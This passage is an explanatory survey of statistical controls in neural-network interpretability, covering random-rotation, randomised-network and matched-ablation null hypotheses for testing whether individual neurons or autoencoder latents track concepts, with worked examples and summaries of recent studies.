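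### Partly canonical axes in language models

The layers of a language model pass information along in a residual stream, a list of numbers to which each block adds its output. No activation function acts on these numbers individually, so Godfrey and colleagues' explanation gives no direct reason for the stream's axes to be special. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested these axes in 12 models from six families, the largest with 3 billion parameters. A "neuron" here is one position in the residual stream.

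Their measure works as follows when the target is another language model:

1. Both models process the same 627 sentences.
2. For each neuron of the target model, the analyst finds the neuron of the first model with the strongest correlation, positive or negative, on 60% of the sentences.
3. The analyst measures the correlation of each matched pair on a separate 20% of the sentences and averages the results.
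4. The analyst rotates the first model's axes at random and repeats the matching, with ten rotations in all.

De Varda and colleagues used the same approach for brain scans of people reading the sentences and for linguistic features. The features include yes/no labels, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and word ratings, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is.

| Target | Average advantage of neurons over rotated axes (correlation) | Models with an advantage |
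|---|---|---|
| Another language model | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain scans, two experiments | 0.011 and 0.019 | 12 of 12 in both |
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Category membership ("caterpillars" and "insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The advantages are small but consistent. For other language models, the average correlation is 0.27 with the original neurons and 0.25 after rotation. The p-value for 12 out of 12 is 2/2¹², or about 0.0005, if the models are independent, which is doubtful because four are versions of GPT-2 and three are versions of Mamba. But even if each family counts as a single observation, the p-value for six out of six is 2/2⁶, or about 0.03.

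#### The best rotation

De Varda and colleagues also used gradient descent to find the rotation that best matched each target. This rotation matched better than the original neurons for every model and target. For all language-responsive parts of the brain in the first experiment, the correlation was 0.037 for random rotations, 0.044 for neurons and 0.057 for the best rotation. The correlation for neurons is about a third of the way from random to best, and the second experiment gives a similar result. For other models and linguistic features, the gap between neurons and the best rotation is larger.

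A single rotation fitted to all 16 feature tasks did almost as well as a separate rotation for each. Each model therefore has a set of axes that fits these features better than the neurons' axes do, but training did not align the neurons with it. De Varda and colleagues call the neurons' axes "partially canonical" because they are better than random axes but clearly worse than the best ones.

#### Controls

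One control compares the axis-matching score with representational similarity analysis, which measures whether the same pairs of sentences have similar representations in two models. Rotating either model's representations does not change this measure. In the larger models, this similarity kept rising throughout training, while the axis-matching score peaked early and then dropped. The matching score therefore measures something besides overall similarity.

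Counting only positive correlations puts neurons at a disadvantage in the late layers of GPT-2 XL, where all neurons respond in the same direction to a shared signal. A brain region that responds in the opposite direction then has no good match among the neurons, but it may have one among rotated axes, which combine neurons with positive and negative weights. This makes one of the two brain results marginal, but ignoring the sign of the correlation solves the problem.

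#### How the advantage develops

The advantage could come from the architecture or from training. De Varda and colleagues followed five sizes of the model Pythia through training and compared pairs that differed only in their random seed. Before training, the average advantage of neurons over rotated axes was 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.001 to 0.007. By the end, it was 0.014, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.018. Most of the advantage is therefore learned, although the data cannot rule out a small contribution from the architecture. (Testing the random-direction null before and after training is different from comparing a neuron's score with its score in a randomised network.)

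Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, show that if a task is hard enough, any two minimal networks that solve it will share their special axes as well as their overall geometry. De Varda and colleagues point out that this result applies where an activation function acts on each neuron, so it does not predict special axes in the residual stream. They suggest that the training algorithm Adam may be responsible, because it scales the update of each weight separately. Some positions in the stream may also inherit their behaviour from a few neurons inside the blocks, which do have an activation function. They did not test either explanation.

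#### Vision, hearing and language

In vision and hearing, the axes seem more clearly special. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found that axes agreed between people, between networks with different architectures, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input. De Varda and colleagues report that neurons in convolutional networks and in the perceptual areas of the human brain come much closer to the best possible rotation than those in language models. They hypothesize that language may require the same neurons to help represent many things at once.

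### Special axes with more than one concept

A neuron can correlate with a concept far more strongly than a random direction does and still respond to unrelated things. Suppose a layer has 1,000 uncorrelated neurons, and one of them adds up two independent signals of equal strength, one for dogs and one for dates. Its correlation with each signal is 0.71. If no other neuron responds to dogs or dates, the best of 1,000 randomly rotated axes will typically have a correlation of only about 0.08 with either signal. The neuron therefore far outperforms the random axes for both dogs and dates.

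Neurons can therefore be polysemantic even if their axes are special. De Varda and colleagues found that neurons carry more information about the targets than random directions do, but they note that this does not show that each neuron encodes a single feature. They also found that a linear classifier for these features relies on fewer axes when the axes are neurons than when they are rotated. The classifier can still rely on many neurons, and several classifiers can use the same neuron.

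Some directions may also be easier to interpret than the neurons' axes. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first published in 2024, examined the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few learned directions, called latents. In a random sample, the latents were significantly more interpretable than neurons, and their activations did not correlate strongly with any axis of the residual stream. This does not conflict with the results for rotated axes, because an autoencoder searches for useful directions instead of drawing them at random.

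### Testing one neuron and one concept

The rotation experiments test a whole layer, but an analyst can adapt them to a single neuron–concept pair. If the analyst chose the neuron in advance, they should compare its score with the scores of single random axes. If the neuron is the best of N neurons for the concept, they should compare its score with that of the best of N axes in each rotation. The sign of a rotated axis is arbitrary, so the analyst should use the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC for both neurons and axes.

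This made-up example shows how the result depends on the rest of the layer. A layer has 256 uncorrelated neurons whose activations follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Each concept raises the average activation of neuron 1 by 2, but "outdoors" also raises that of all the other neurons by 0.75:

| Concept | AUC of neuron 1 | AUC of every other neuron | Typical AUC of the best rotated axis |
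|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| "outdoors" | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

For "dog", the analyst rejects the null, because rotation spreads the signal of one neuron over 256 axes. For "outdoors", the best rotated axis beats neuron 1 in most rotations, and the p-value is nearly 0.9. A random axis can combine the small signals of many neurons, and one of the 256 usually does so well. Failing to reject the random-direction null does not contradict the findings that neuron 1 is associated with outdoor scenes and is the preferred neuron for that concept, with 0.92 against 0.70 for the others.

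If the analyst had chosen neuron 1 in advance, the p-value for "outdoors" would be 0.008, because only about 0.8% of single random axes have an AUC of at least 0.92. Even this version of the test fails if the concept is easy to read in most directions. If "outdoors" raised the activation of every neuron by 2, for example, about a third of random axes would do at least as well as neuron 1, and the p-value would be 0.32.

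Neurons with unusually large activations can cause the opposite error. If one of the 256 neurons varies 100 times as much as each of the others, a typical rotated axis has a correlation of about 0.99 with that neuron, so the rotation produces 256 near-copies of it instead of 256 different mixtures. If that neuron has nothing to do with dogs, almost any neuron with a modest association with dogs will score higher than the rotated axes. For a related reason, De Varda and colleagues left out certain tokens, such as the first in a sentence, whose activations were so large that they inflated the results.

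The analyst can avoid this by giving all neurons the same standard deviation before rotating them. Rescaling changes the distances between inputs, so the test then compares neurons with random directions in the rescaled layer. If a neuron beats the rotated axes only without rescaling, this is probably because a few high-variance neurons dominate those axes.

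## Comparing a trained network with a randomised one

Rotating a layer's axes keeps everything the network has learned. Even if a neuron scores higher than the rotated axes, its association with a concept may therefore still come from the input data or the architecture. The randomised-network null hypothesis is that the trained network scores no better than the same architecture with randomised weights. To test it, the analyst draws new weights at random, runs the same inputs through the randomised network, and scores its neurons on the same labels.

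The analyst can redraw all the weights or only some of them. In a language model, for example, they can keep the embeddings, the learned lists of numbers that represent each token before the first block. They can also go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. Each choice answers a different question:

| What the analyst replaces | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
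| All weights | the architecture and the inputs | Does the neuron follow the concept better than neurons in a network that has learned nothing? |
| All weights except the embeddings | the learned embeddings as well | Do the trained blocks add anything to what the embeddings already carry? |
| The weights of one block | all other weights | Did training this block strengthen the association? |
| The final weights, with those of an earlier checkpoint | the training up to that point | Did the association grow later in training? |

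A single checkpoint gives only one draw from the null distribution, so the p-value cannot be below 1/2. A proper test needs checkpoints from many training runs with different random seeds.

The size of the random weights also affects the comparison. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared two ways of randomising a language model. One used the model's weights from before training, and the other used random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. The second gave results closer to the trained model's, probably because training changes the size of the weights. An analyst who redraws weights at their initial size may therefore reject the null partly because of this difference in size.

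### How an untrained neuron can follow a concept

Random weights mix the input columns together but don't remove all the information in them. If a column already reflects a diagnosis, as some do in TabPFN's hospital records, any neuron that gives that column some weight will correlate with the diagnosis to some extent, even if the weights are random.

A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Each input consists of 100 numbers with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the concept shifts the input by a distance of 5 in one direction. A neuron whose weights pointed exactly in this direction would have an AUC of 0.9998. An untrained neuron has random weights, which usually point almost at right angles to this direction. The concept typically shifts its activation by only about a third of a standard deviation, which gives an AUC of 0.59 if the activation rises or 0.41 if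 it falls.

Some untrained neurons align more closely with the concept than others by chance. In a layer of 1,000, the best one typically has an AUC of about 0.87. If 500 of 50,000 inputs have the concept, this is 28 standard errors above 0.5. The association would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for millions of neuron–concept pairs. It would also replicate on new inputs because it is real, even though training did not produce it.

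### The dead salmon test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study that found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. The researchers had shown the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. In AI interpretability, a "dead salmon" is an analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

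The study's example is a version of BERT with random weights. The study averaged each layer's activations over the tokens in each of 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. Many of these averages correlated with positive or negative sentiment with p-values below 0.05, and a simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance. A correction for multiple testing would probably remove these correlations. The harder cases are effects far above chance but no larger than in a randomised network.

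For those cases, the study proposes a test that repeats the entire analysis on B randomised networks. The analyst uses the usual Monte Carlo formula to compare the trained network's score, such as probe accuracy, with the B scores from the randomised networks.

The study ran three experiments with 100 randomised networks each. All three tested probes that read a whole layer, so they are not tests of single neurons:

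| What the probe predicts | Trained network | Weights redrawn | Layers that beat the randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 IMDb sentences | BERT | all | none |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences | BERT | all | middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of place names | Pythia-160M | all except the embeddings | late layers |

In the sentiment experiment, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than chance, but so did the random networks. A random network gives each word its own pattern of activations, and the average over a sentence retains some information about which words it contains. A probe can then learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. The trained network's advantage grew in later layers, so the lack of significance does not show that training contributed nothing.

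Part-of-speech probes can similarly learn the usual tag of each word, as they do in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. The middle layers of the trained BERT still outperformed the random networks, but by much less than they outperformed a baseline that always guesses the most common tag.

For place names, the study measured R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts. R² was about 0.45 for the embeddings alone and fell to about 0.38 after the last randomised block. The trained blocks did slightly better, and by the final layers their R² was about 25 standard deviations above the random baseline. With 100 random networks, the p-value cannot go below 0.0099 however large the gap, so it is useful to report the gap in standard deviations as well.

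The embeddings in this experiment came from the trained model, so the R² of 0.45 may be largely a product of training. The comparison shows what the later blocks added. To measure the full effect of training, the analyst would have to randomise the embeddings too.

### Testing a single neuron

The same procedure works for a single neuron and a single concept:

1. The analyst finds the neuron in the trained layer with the highest score for the concept.
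2. The analyst redraws the weights and runs the same inputs through the network.
3. The analyst scores every neuron in the same layer of the random network and records the highest score.
4. The analyst repeats steps 2 and 3, for example with 99 random networks, and calculates the p-value from the recorded scores.

In the example with 100 input numbers, suppose the best neuron in a trained layer of 1,000 has an AUC of 0.90. About 9% of untrained layers contain a neuron that does at least as well, so the p-value is about 0.09. If the AUC were 0.95, only about one untrained layer in 2,000 would contain a neuron that does at least as well. The analyst would probably find no such neuron in 99 untrained layers and report a p-value of 0.01.

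If the analyst chose the neuron before looking at its score, the search in step 3 is unnecessary. The 113th neuron of a trained layer doesn't correspond to the 113th neuron of a random layer, because random weights are drawn the same way at every position. The analyst can therefore estimate the p-value as the share of all neurons in the random layers that score at least as high. About 1 in 10,000 of these neurons has an AUC of at least 0.90, whereas the best of 1,000 neurons reaches that score in about 9 in 100 random layers.

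In a search over several concepts, the scores again have to be comparable. For each concept, the analyst can subtract the average of the random networks' best scores from the trained network's score, then divide by the standard deviation of those best scores.

The comparison can give opposite results for a layer probe and a single neuron. In the example, the 1,000 untrained neurons together preserve all 100 input numbers, as long as there is no activation function. A linear probe with enough training data could therefore detect the concept almost perfectly in the untrained layer, so the trained layer could do little better. But a trained neuron with an AUC of 0.99 would easily beat the best untrained one. In that case, training has concentrated the information in one neuron without making more of it available to the probe. The sentiment result for BERT therefore does not rule out that BERT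 has a neuron that tracks sentiment better than any neuron in a random network.

### Autoencoders trained on random language models

Other comparisons with random networks examine the latents of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. Like a neuron, a latent has one value per token, so the same association scores apply. But here an analyst can randomise the language model, the autoencoder, or both.

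Heap and colleagues randomised Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on both the randomised and the trained versions. They used 100 million tokens of text for most autoencoders. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had the language model Llama 3.1 describe what activated each one. Llama then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in new text activated the latent, and the description's score was the AUC of these judgements.

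The scores for trained and randomised versions of the largest Pythia model overlapped, but in smaller models the randomised versions scored lower. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random embedding for every token, so that two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common. The scores fell to near chance. A randomised model can therefore produce latents that are easy to describe, but apparently only if each word has a consistent representation.

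The latents differed between trained and randomised models. In a Pythia-6.9B model before training, one latent was active on the word "trainers" and another on "papers". Heap and colleagues measured this narrowness by the entropy of a latent's activation over tokens, which is zero if the latent is active on only one token. The entropy rose in later layers of trained models but tended to stay lower in randomised models. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

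One possible explanation is that language consists of sparse features, of which only a few are present at a time. If z is the list of features, most of them zero, and x = Dz is the input to a layer, a random weight matrix W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z.

The same features are still there but in new directions, so an autoencoder can find them again. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make data look sparser than it was, even when the input is pure noise. They leave open which of these effects explains their results.

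In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found a clearer difference when they tested specific concepts. They trained autoencoders with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, using both the trained model and the same model before training. They then ran a probing test on 35 yes/no tasks, such as recognising a person's profession, the language of a text or the topic of a news article. For each task, they picked the latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples and measured how well those latents classified new texts.

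The autoencoders for the trained model did significantly better on this test. Those for the random model did about as well as direct probes of the layer's activations, or worse. Even probes that used the whole layer were more accurate for the trained model (94%) than for the random one (84%), but the random layer already carried much of the information.

Descriptions of latents scored only slightly higher for the trained model, which is closer to the result of Heap and colleagues. The random model did better on a test that removes the latents for one concept and checks whether only the probe for that concept becomes less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this result because the random model's probes were less accurate to begin with.

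The two studies are easier to reconcile given what each counts as a concept. A latent can get a high description score by responding to any consistent pattern, whether that is the word *trainers* or "economic development". In a test with a fixed list of concepts, a latent that responds to one word scores well only if that word helps with a task. A random model's latents can therefore be as easy to describe as a trained model's and still do worse on professions or news topics. Both studies mostly compared one or a few random models with a trained one, so they measure the size of the gap but do not provide a p-value like that of the dead salmon test.

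### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which calculates how active each latent is, and a decoder, which gives each latent a direction for reconstructing the layer's activations. They tested three baselines:

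- a decoder fixed at random directions
- a decoder that can learn but has to stay close to its random starting directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8)
- an encoder fixed at random directions, so that the autoencoder learns only the decoder and the threshold at which each latent becomes active

These are average results from three training runs for one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B:

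| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing accuracy with one latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

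Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but no single baseline does so on every measure. The probing score of 0.69 comes from the baseline with a fixed decoder, and the editing score of 0.73 comes from the one whose decoder stayed close to its random start. Across two types of autoencoder and three layers, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing, and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing.

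The comparisons without a significant difference are weak evidence of a match, because each autoencoder had only three runs. For the probing accuracies of 0.72 and 0.69, the one-sided p-value is about 0.09. With six runs each and the same averages and spread, it would be about 0.02.

The fixed encoder is the most relevant baseline for tests of association, because it is the only version in which a latent's activation comes from a random direction. Its probing accuracy was significantly lower than the fully trained autoencoder's, and only about 30% of its latents had a description score above 0.7. The fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90 on that score, and the version whose decoder stayed close to its random start averaged 0.88. The two versions with a restricted decoder could still learn when each latent should be active, so their good results are not evidence that random latents are as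 strongly associated with concepts as learned ones.

An accuracy of 0.64 is well above the 0.50 expected from guessing, and close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues report for probes on a few individual neurons of the same layer. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, and their autoencoders for this layer had 73,728 latents. A study that reports the best latent for a concept should therefore compare it with the best latent from an equally large random set.

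None of this tests the randomised-network null, because the language model was trained in every case. The comparison with the fixed encoder is closer to the random-direction null, since it is between learned and random directions in the same trained layer.

### Specialised neurons in a small network

Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, studied neurons directly, using small networks and artificial data whose relevant structure is known. Each input consists of 60 numbers and belongs to one of 25 clusters. Each cluster has its own pair of these numbers, one that helps to identify the cluster and one that determines the correct output. The networks had one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and received no cluster labels.

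Abedsoltan and colleagues call a neuron specialised if its weights are almost entirely on the two numbers that matter for one cluster, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. They counted only active neurons, the smallest set responsible for 99.9% of the layer's total importance by their measure. They also checked whether more than half of a specialised neuron's squared activation came from its own cluster:

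| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised, as a share of active neurons | Respond mainly to their own cluster, as a share of specialised neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% |

For comparison, they randomised the direction of each active neuron's weights separately for the 25 numbers that identify clusters and the 25 that determine outputs, without changing the overall size of the weights in each group. Practically none of the randomised neurons were specialised.

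This was almost certain, according to an original calculation. A neuron qualifies only if at least 81% of its squared weight within one of the groups falls on a single number. A neuron with a random direction has at most about a 1 in 50 million chance of qualifying. Chance alignment therefore cannot explain the specialised neurons, but a much weaker effect of training would also look impressive against this baseline.

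A comparison based on activations would be harder to pass. If the weights of an untrained layer have no preferred direction, the best of its 4,096 neurons would typically have a pre-activation AUC of about 0.68 for membership of a given cluster. Specialised weights also do not guarantee selective activations, since more than half of the specialised GELU neurons got most of their squared activation from other clusters.

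### Associations that training did not add

A common and correct objection to the randomised-network null is that a neuron can follow a concept well without beating a random network. The untrained neuron with an AUC of 0.87 in the earlier example does respond to the concept and could serve as a rough detector. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about parts of speech. The layers that failed its test still contain part-of-speech information, but much of it was already in the token embeddings and survived the random layers.

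Failing to reject the null therefore counts against a different claim, that training added or strengthened the association. This evidence is weak if the analyst used few random networks or if the scores are already close to their maximum. To claim that training added nothing, an analyst should report a confidence interval for the difference between the trained and random networks, and show that it excludes any difference large enough to matter.

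Rejecting the null shows that the trained weights produce a higher score than random weights do, but not that the network needed the concept for its task. For example, an image classifier might learn to detect fur because fur helps it recognise many animals. Its neurons would then be more strongly associated with "dog" than random neurons are, even if none of its classes were dogs. Comparing the network with others trained on different tasks would help to determine whether its task required the concept.

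The choice of concept also affects how informative the test is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests adding a target that a linear probe cannot decode from the tokens themselves. One example is whether "bank" means a riverbank or a financial institution, which depends on the surrounding words. Random networks should do much worse on such a concept than on one that depends on single words, so a trained neuron can exceed the random baseline by a wider margin.

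## Comparing the effect of removing a neuron with that of removing another

The null hypotheses so far concern how a neuron's activations relate to labels, not what later layers do with those activations. A neuron can follow a concept perfectly and still have no influence on the output.

A network with three nodes shows this. Two neurons each output 1 for photographs with a dog and 0 for all others, and a third node computes the network's answer:

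answer = 0 × neuron 1 + 1 × neuron 2.

Both neurons have an AUC of 1 for "dog". Because their activations are identical, any test that uses only activations and labels gives the same result for both. Removing neuron 1 changes none of the network's answers, but removing neuron 2 makes the network miss every dog.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found a milder version of this in multilingual BERT. They ranked 768 neurons by how much each reveals about grammatical attributes such as tense, in 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. Two rankings came from probes, and a third used the difference in average activation between labels. The third ranking was not the best for probing, but changing its top neurons affected the model's predictions more. The information in the neurons only partly overlapped with the information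 the model used.

### The matched-ablation null

To test whether a network uses a neuron, the analyst removes (ablates) the neuron and measures how much the loss rises. A language model's loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, measured in nats. This loss is also called the token's surprisal, and is unrelated to the surprisal score in the TabPFN study.

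For neuron i, let Δᵢ(need) be the average rise in loss on inputs that need the concept and Δᵢ(other) the average rise on inputs that don't. The specific effect is

eᵢ = Δᵢ(need) − Δᵢ(other).

An input needs the concept if the correct output depends on that concept. A sentence can mention a dog even if the next word has nothing to do with dogs.

The matched-ablation null hypothesis is that the neuron's specific effect is no larger than that of a comparable neuron, one in the same layer that is active about as often and as strongly. The analyst samples comparable neurons, removes them one at a time, and calculates the p-value from their specific effects with the same formula as for random shuffles.

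"Removing" a neuron also needs a definition. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. Setting it to its average of 2 removes the distinction. Setting it to 0 puts it below its value for false statements, which could harm the model's answers on true statements and even improve them on false ones. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) therefore treats each kind of ablation as a different dose of the same intervention. For a fair comparison, the neuron and its controls should at least receive the same kind of ablation.

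### Why the controls have to match

In this made-up example, an analyst tests a very active neuron for "dog" against two sets of 99 controls. Losses are in nats:

| Neuron removed | Rise in loss, inputs that need "dog" | Rise in loss, other inputs | Specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Random neurons | 0.004 on average | 0.004 on average | 0 on average, standard deviation 0.002 |
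| Matched neurons | 0.35 on average | 0.35 on average | 0 on average, standard deviation 0.20 |

The candidate is 50 standard deviations above the random neurons, so none of the 99 scores as high and the p-value is 0.01. Among the matched neurons, about 31 of 99 score at least as high, and the p-value is about 0.32. Removing a very active neuron does a lot of damage, which is rarely equal on two sets of inputs because one set may have longer sentences or rarer words. Subtracting the loss on other inputs therefore doesn't make up for unmatched controls.

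Matching doesn't make the subtraction unnecessary either. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for neurons that were highly active on four very different prompts. They use "neuron" for a row or column of any weight matrix, including those in attention. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they found 90 such neurons, or 0.0072% of the total:

| Benchmark | Intact model | 90 highly active neurons removed | 90 random neurons removed |
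|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.713 | 0 | 0.706 |
| Mathematics (Math500) | 0.496 | 0 | 0.486 |
| Multilingual mathematics (MGSM) | 0.792 | 0 | 0.770 |
| Programming (EvalPlus) | 0.532 | 0 | 0.545 |

Someone who tested only mathematics could easily have reported 90 mathematics neurons and supported the claim with a random control. Removing high-norm neurons or much larger random sets did not cause the same collapse, so high activity may not be the whole reason these neurons matter.

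In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared removing sparse autoencoder latents that respond to a single word with removing matched controls. Each control came from the same autoencoder as its matched latent and had an average activation within a factor of two of that latent's. In 178 of 208 layers, removing the single-word latents lowered the model's score for their word significantly more than removing the controls did, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

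Their data also show why controls should come from the same layer. In one set of autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, removing a latent lowered the word's score by an average of 0.006 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.182 in the last quarter. A latent from a late layer would therefore look important compared with controls from early layers, regardless of what it responded to.

For groups of latents, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random latents to the control group until their combined contribution to the residual stream is about as large as that of the group under test, so the two groups can contain different numbers of latents.

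Matching on activity can also select controls that respond to the same concept. If a neuron is highly active only because the test set is full of dogs, controls with the same activity on that set may be dog neurons too. The analyst should therefore measure activity on ordinary inputs.

### An audit of parallels with the brain

In August 2026, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, published an audit of claims that language models resemble brains. They tested 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, and applied four controls:

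- They chose neurons, directions and settings on one part of the data and scored them on another.
- They expressed the strength of an intervention as a fraction of the length of the residual stream's activation vector.
- They checked that a concept's direction favoured that concept over a control concept, that the control's direction did the opposite, and that random directions did neither.
- They compared scores with those for shuffled labels or made-up concepts and reported bootstrap intervals.

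Some claims depended on how the researchers measured the effects, including the claim that steering, which adds a concept's direction to the activations, works better in larger models. The same raw setting added between 12% and 27% of the residual stream's length, depending on the model, so steering strength differed between models. With comparable strengths, and with the layer and strength chosen on separate concepts, the effect grew by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). This result shows no clear trend but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

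Single neurons worked less well than directions. Fixing the value of the neuron most selective for a concept degraded the output and did not bring up the concept. In one representative model, the selectivity of such neurons also fell from about 6 standard deviations to about 2 on new data.

#### Removing Chinese or English neurons

The audit's test of language neurons comes closest to the matched-ablation null. Wu and colleagues used 44 Chinese sentences and their English translations, with 32 pairs for choosing neurons and 12 for testing. They ranked neurons by activation times gradient, an estimate of how much each neuron affects the loss, and set the top fraction to zero.

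In an illustration from Llama-3.1-8B, removing the Chinese-selective neurons raised the average surprisal by 10.7 nats per token on a Chinese sentence and by 0.5 on an English one. A rise of 10.7 nats divides a token's probability by about 44,000, and a rise of 0.5 divides it by about 1.6. The small rise for English matters because removing neurons that the whole model depends on, like the 90 that Ji and colleagues found, would have raised the surprisal sharply on both sentences.

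This example is one pair of sentences in the model with the largest difference among the 17. Across all the test sentences, removing that model's Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese by 9.8 nats more than English. The median difference among the models was 4.6 nats and the smallest was 1.0. The difference was significant in all 17.

Removing English-selective neurons gave much weaker results. It hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five of the 17 models, and the estimates ranged from −4.2 to 3.7. A double dissociation, in which each removal mainly harms its own language, therefore appeared only in those five.

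One possible reason is that Chinese text is easier to disrupt in these models. If any damage hurt Chinese by 3 nats more than English, the Chinese result would be 3 too high and the English result 3 too low. Adding the two results cancels this difference, and Wu and colleagues found a significantly positive sum in every model. For Llama-3.1-8B it is 9.8 − 0.7 = 9.1. The sum compares two sets of neurons that the researchers chose in the same way, so each set is a better control for the other than the audit's random sets, which matched only the number of neurons.

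The method for choosing neurons also mattered. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by the difference in activation between the languages, Chinese and English were each significant in seven of the nine models they tested. By these counts the asymmetry disappears, although they describe it as reversed. Under both methods, most models have some neurons whose removal harms one language more than the other.

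### Neurons for personality traits

Researchers can also force neurons to high or low values instead of removing them. This tests whether the neurons can push the model towards a concept, not whether the model needs them. Harada and Hamada (2026) did this with the Big Five personality traits in *Psychological Concept Neurons*.

Harada and Hamada used the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire, each labelled with one trait. For each neuron and trait, they sorted the statements by activation and computed the average precision. This is the share of statements so far that have the trait, calculated at each statement with the trait and then averaged. It is 1 if all the statements with the trait come first. They then selected the top 30% of neurons for each trait. This cutoff would select just as many neurons in a network without any trait neurons.

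To move a statement from one trait to another, they set the neurons for the new trait to their 99th percentile and those for the old trait to their 1st. They measured two outcomes in Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Outcome | Neurons changed | Cases that moved to the intended trait |
|---|---|---|
| Label from a linear probe | top 30% in layer 16 | more than 80% for some traits |
| Trait name that the model generates | top 30% in the whole model | up to about 50% |
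| Trait name that the model generates | top 30% in layer 16 | close to none |

The change in the probe is the less surprising result. These neurons add their output to the residual stream, which the probe reads, and the researchers chose them because their activations track the probe's labels. The second outcome is closer to behaviour, but it is one word from a list of five, not free text. Many changes also went to the wrong trait, often extraversion.

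Harada and Hamada report no comparison with other neurons. Forcing 30% of a model's neurons to extreme values is a drastic change that might alter some labels regardless of which neurons were chosen. A suitable control would repeat both the selection and the intervention with shuffled trait labels. This would also account for choosing and testing the neurons on the same statements.

### Why removing one neuron may do nothing

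A high p-value in a matched-ablation test is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the neuron, because other neurons may do the same job. Suppose the answer in the three-node network is now the larger of the two neurons' outputs. Removing either neuron doesn't change the answer, since the other still detects every dog. Each neuron has a specific effect of zero, although the network can't recognise dogs if both are removed.

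McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in language models in *The Hydra Effect*. When they removed one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might be expected to encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found the effect when single attention heads were removed, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

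Ahmad and colleagues offer a different explanation. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. Many later components already counteracted these core neurons in the intact model. Suppose a core neuron adds 10 to the score for "true" and a later neuron responds by subtracting 4. Removing the core neuron removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 6. The drop is smaller because the later neuron stops subtracting, although it looks as if that neuron has started compensating for the loss.

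The core neurons could influence 81 later components. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the core signal, and 52 of those 68 responded in the opposite direction. This proportionality held only within the normal range of activations.

Removing latents can have a detectable effect even when the model compensates. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cho and colleagues found a significant effect in 31 of 32 layers, yet about 98% of the latents' words stayed within twice their original rank in that layer's predictions after removal. For Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with autoencoders from another family, the figure was 62% to 71%. The same test can therefore reject the null whether or not the model depends heavily on the latents.

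### Removing groups

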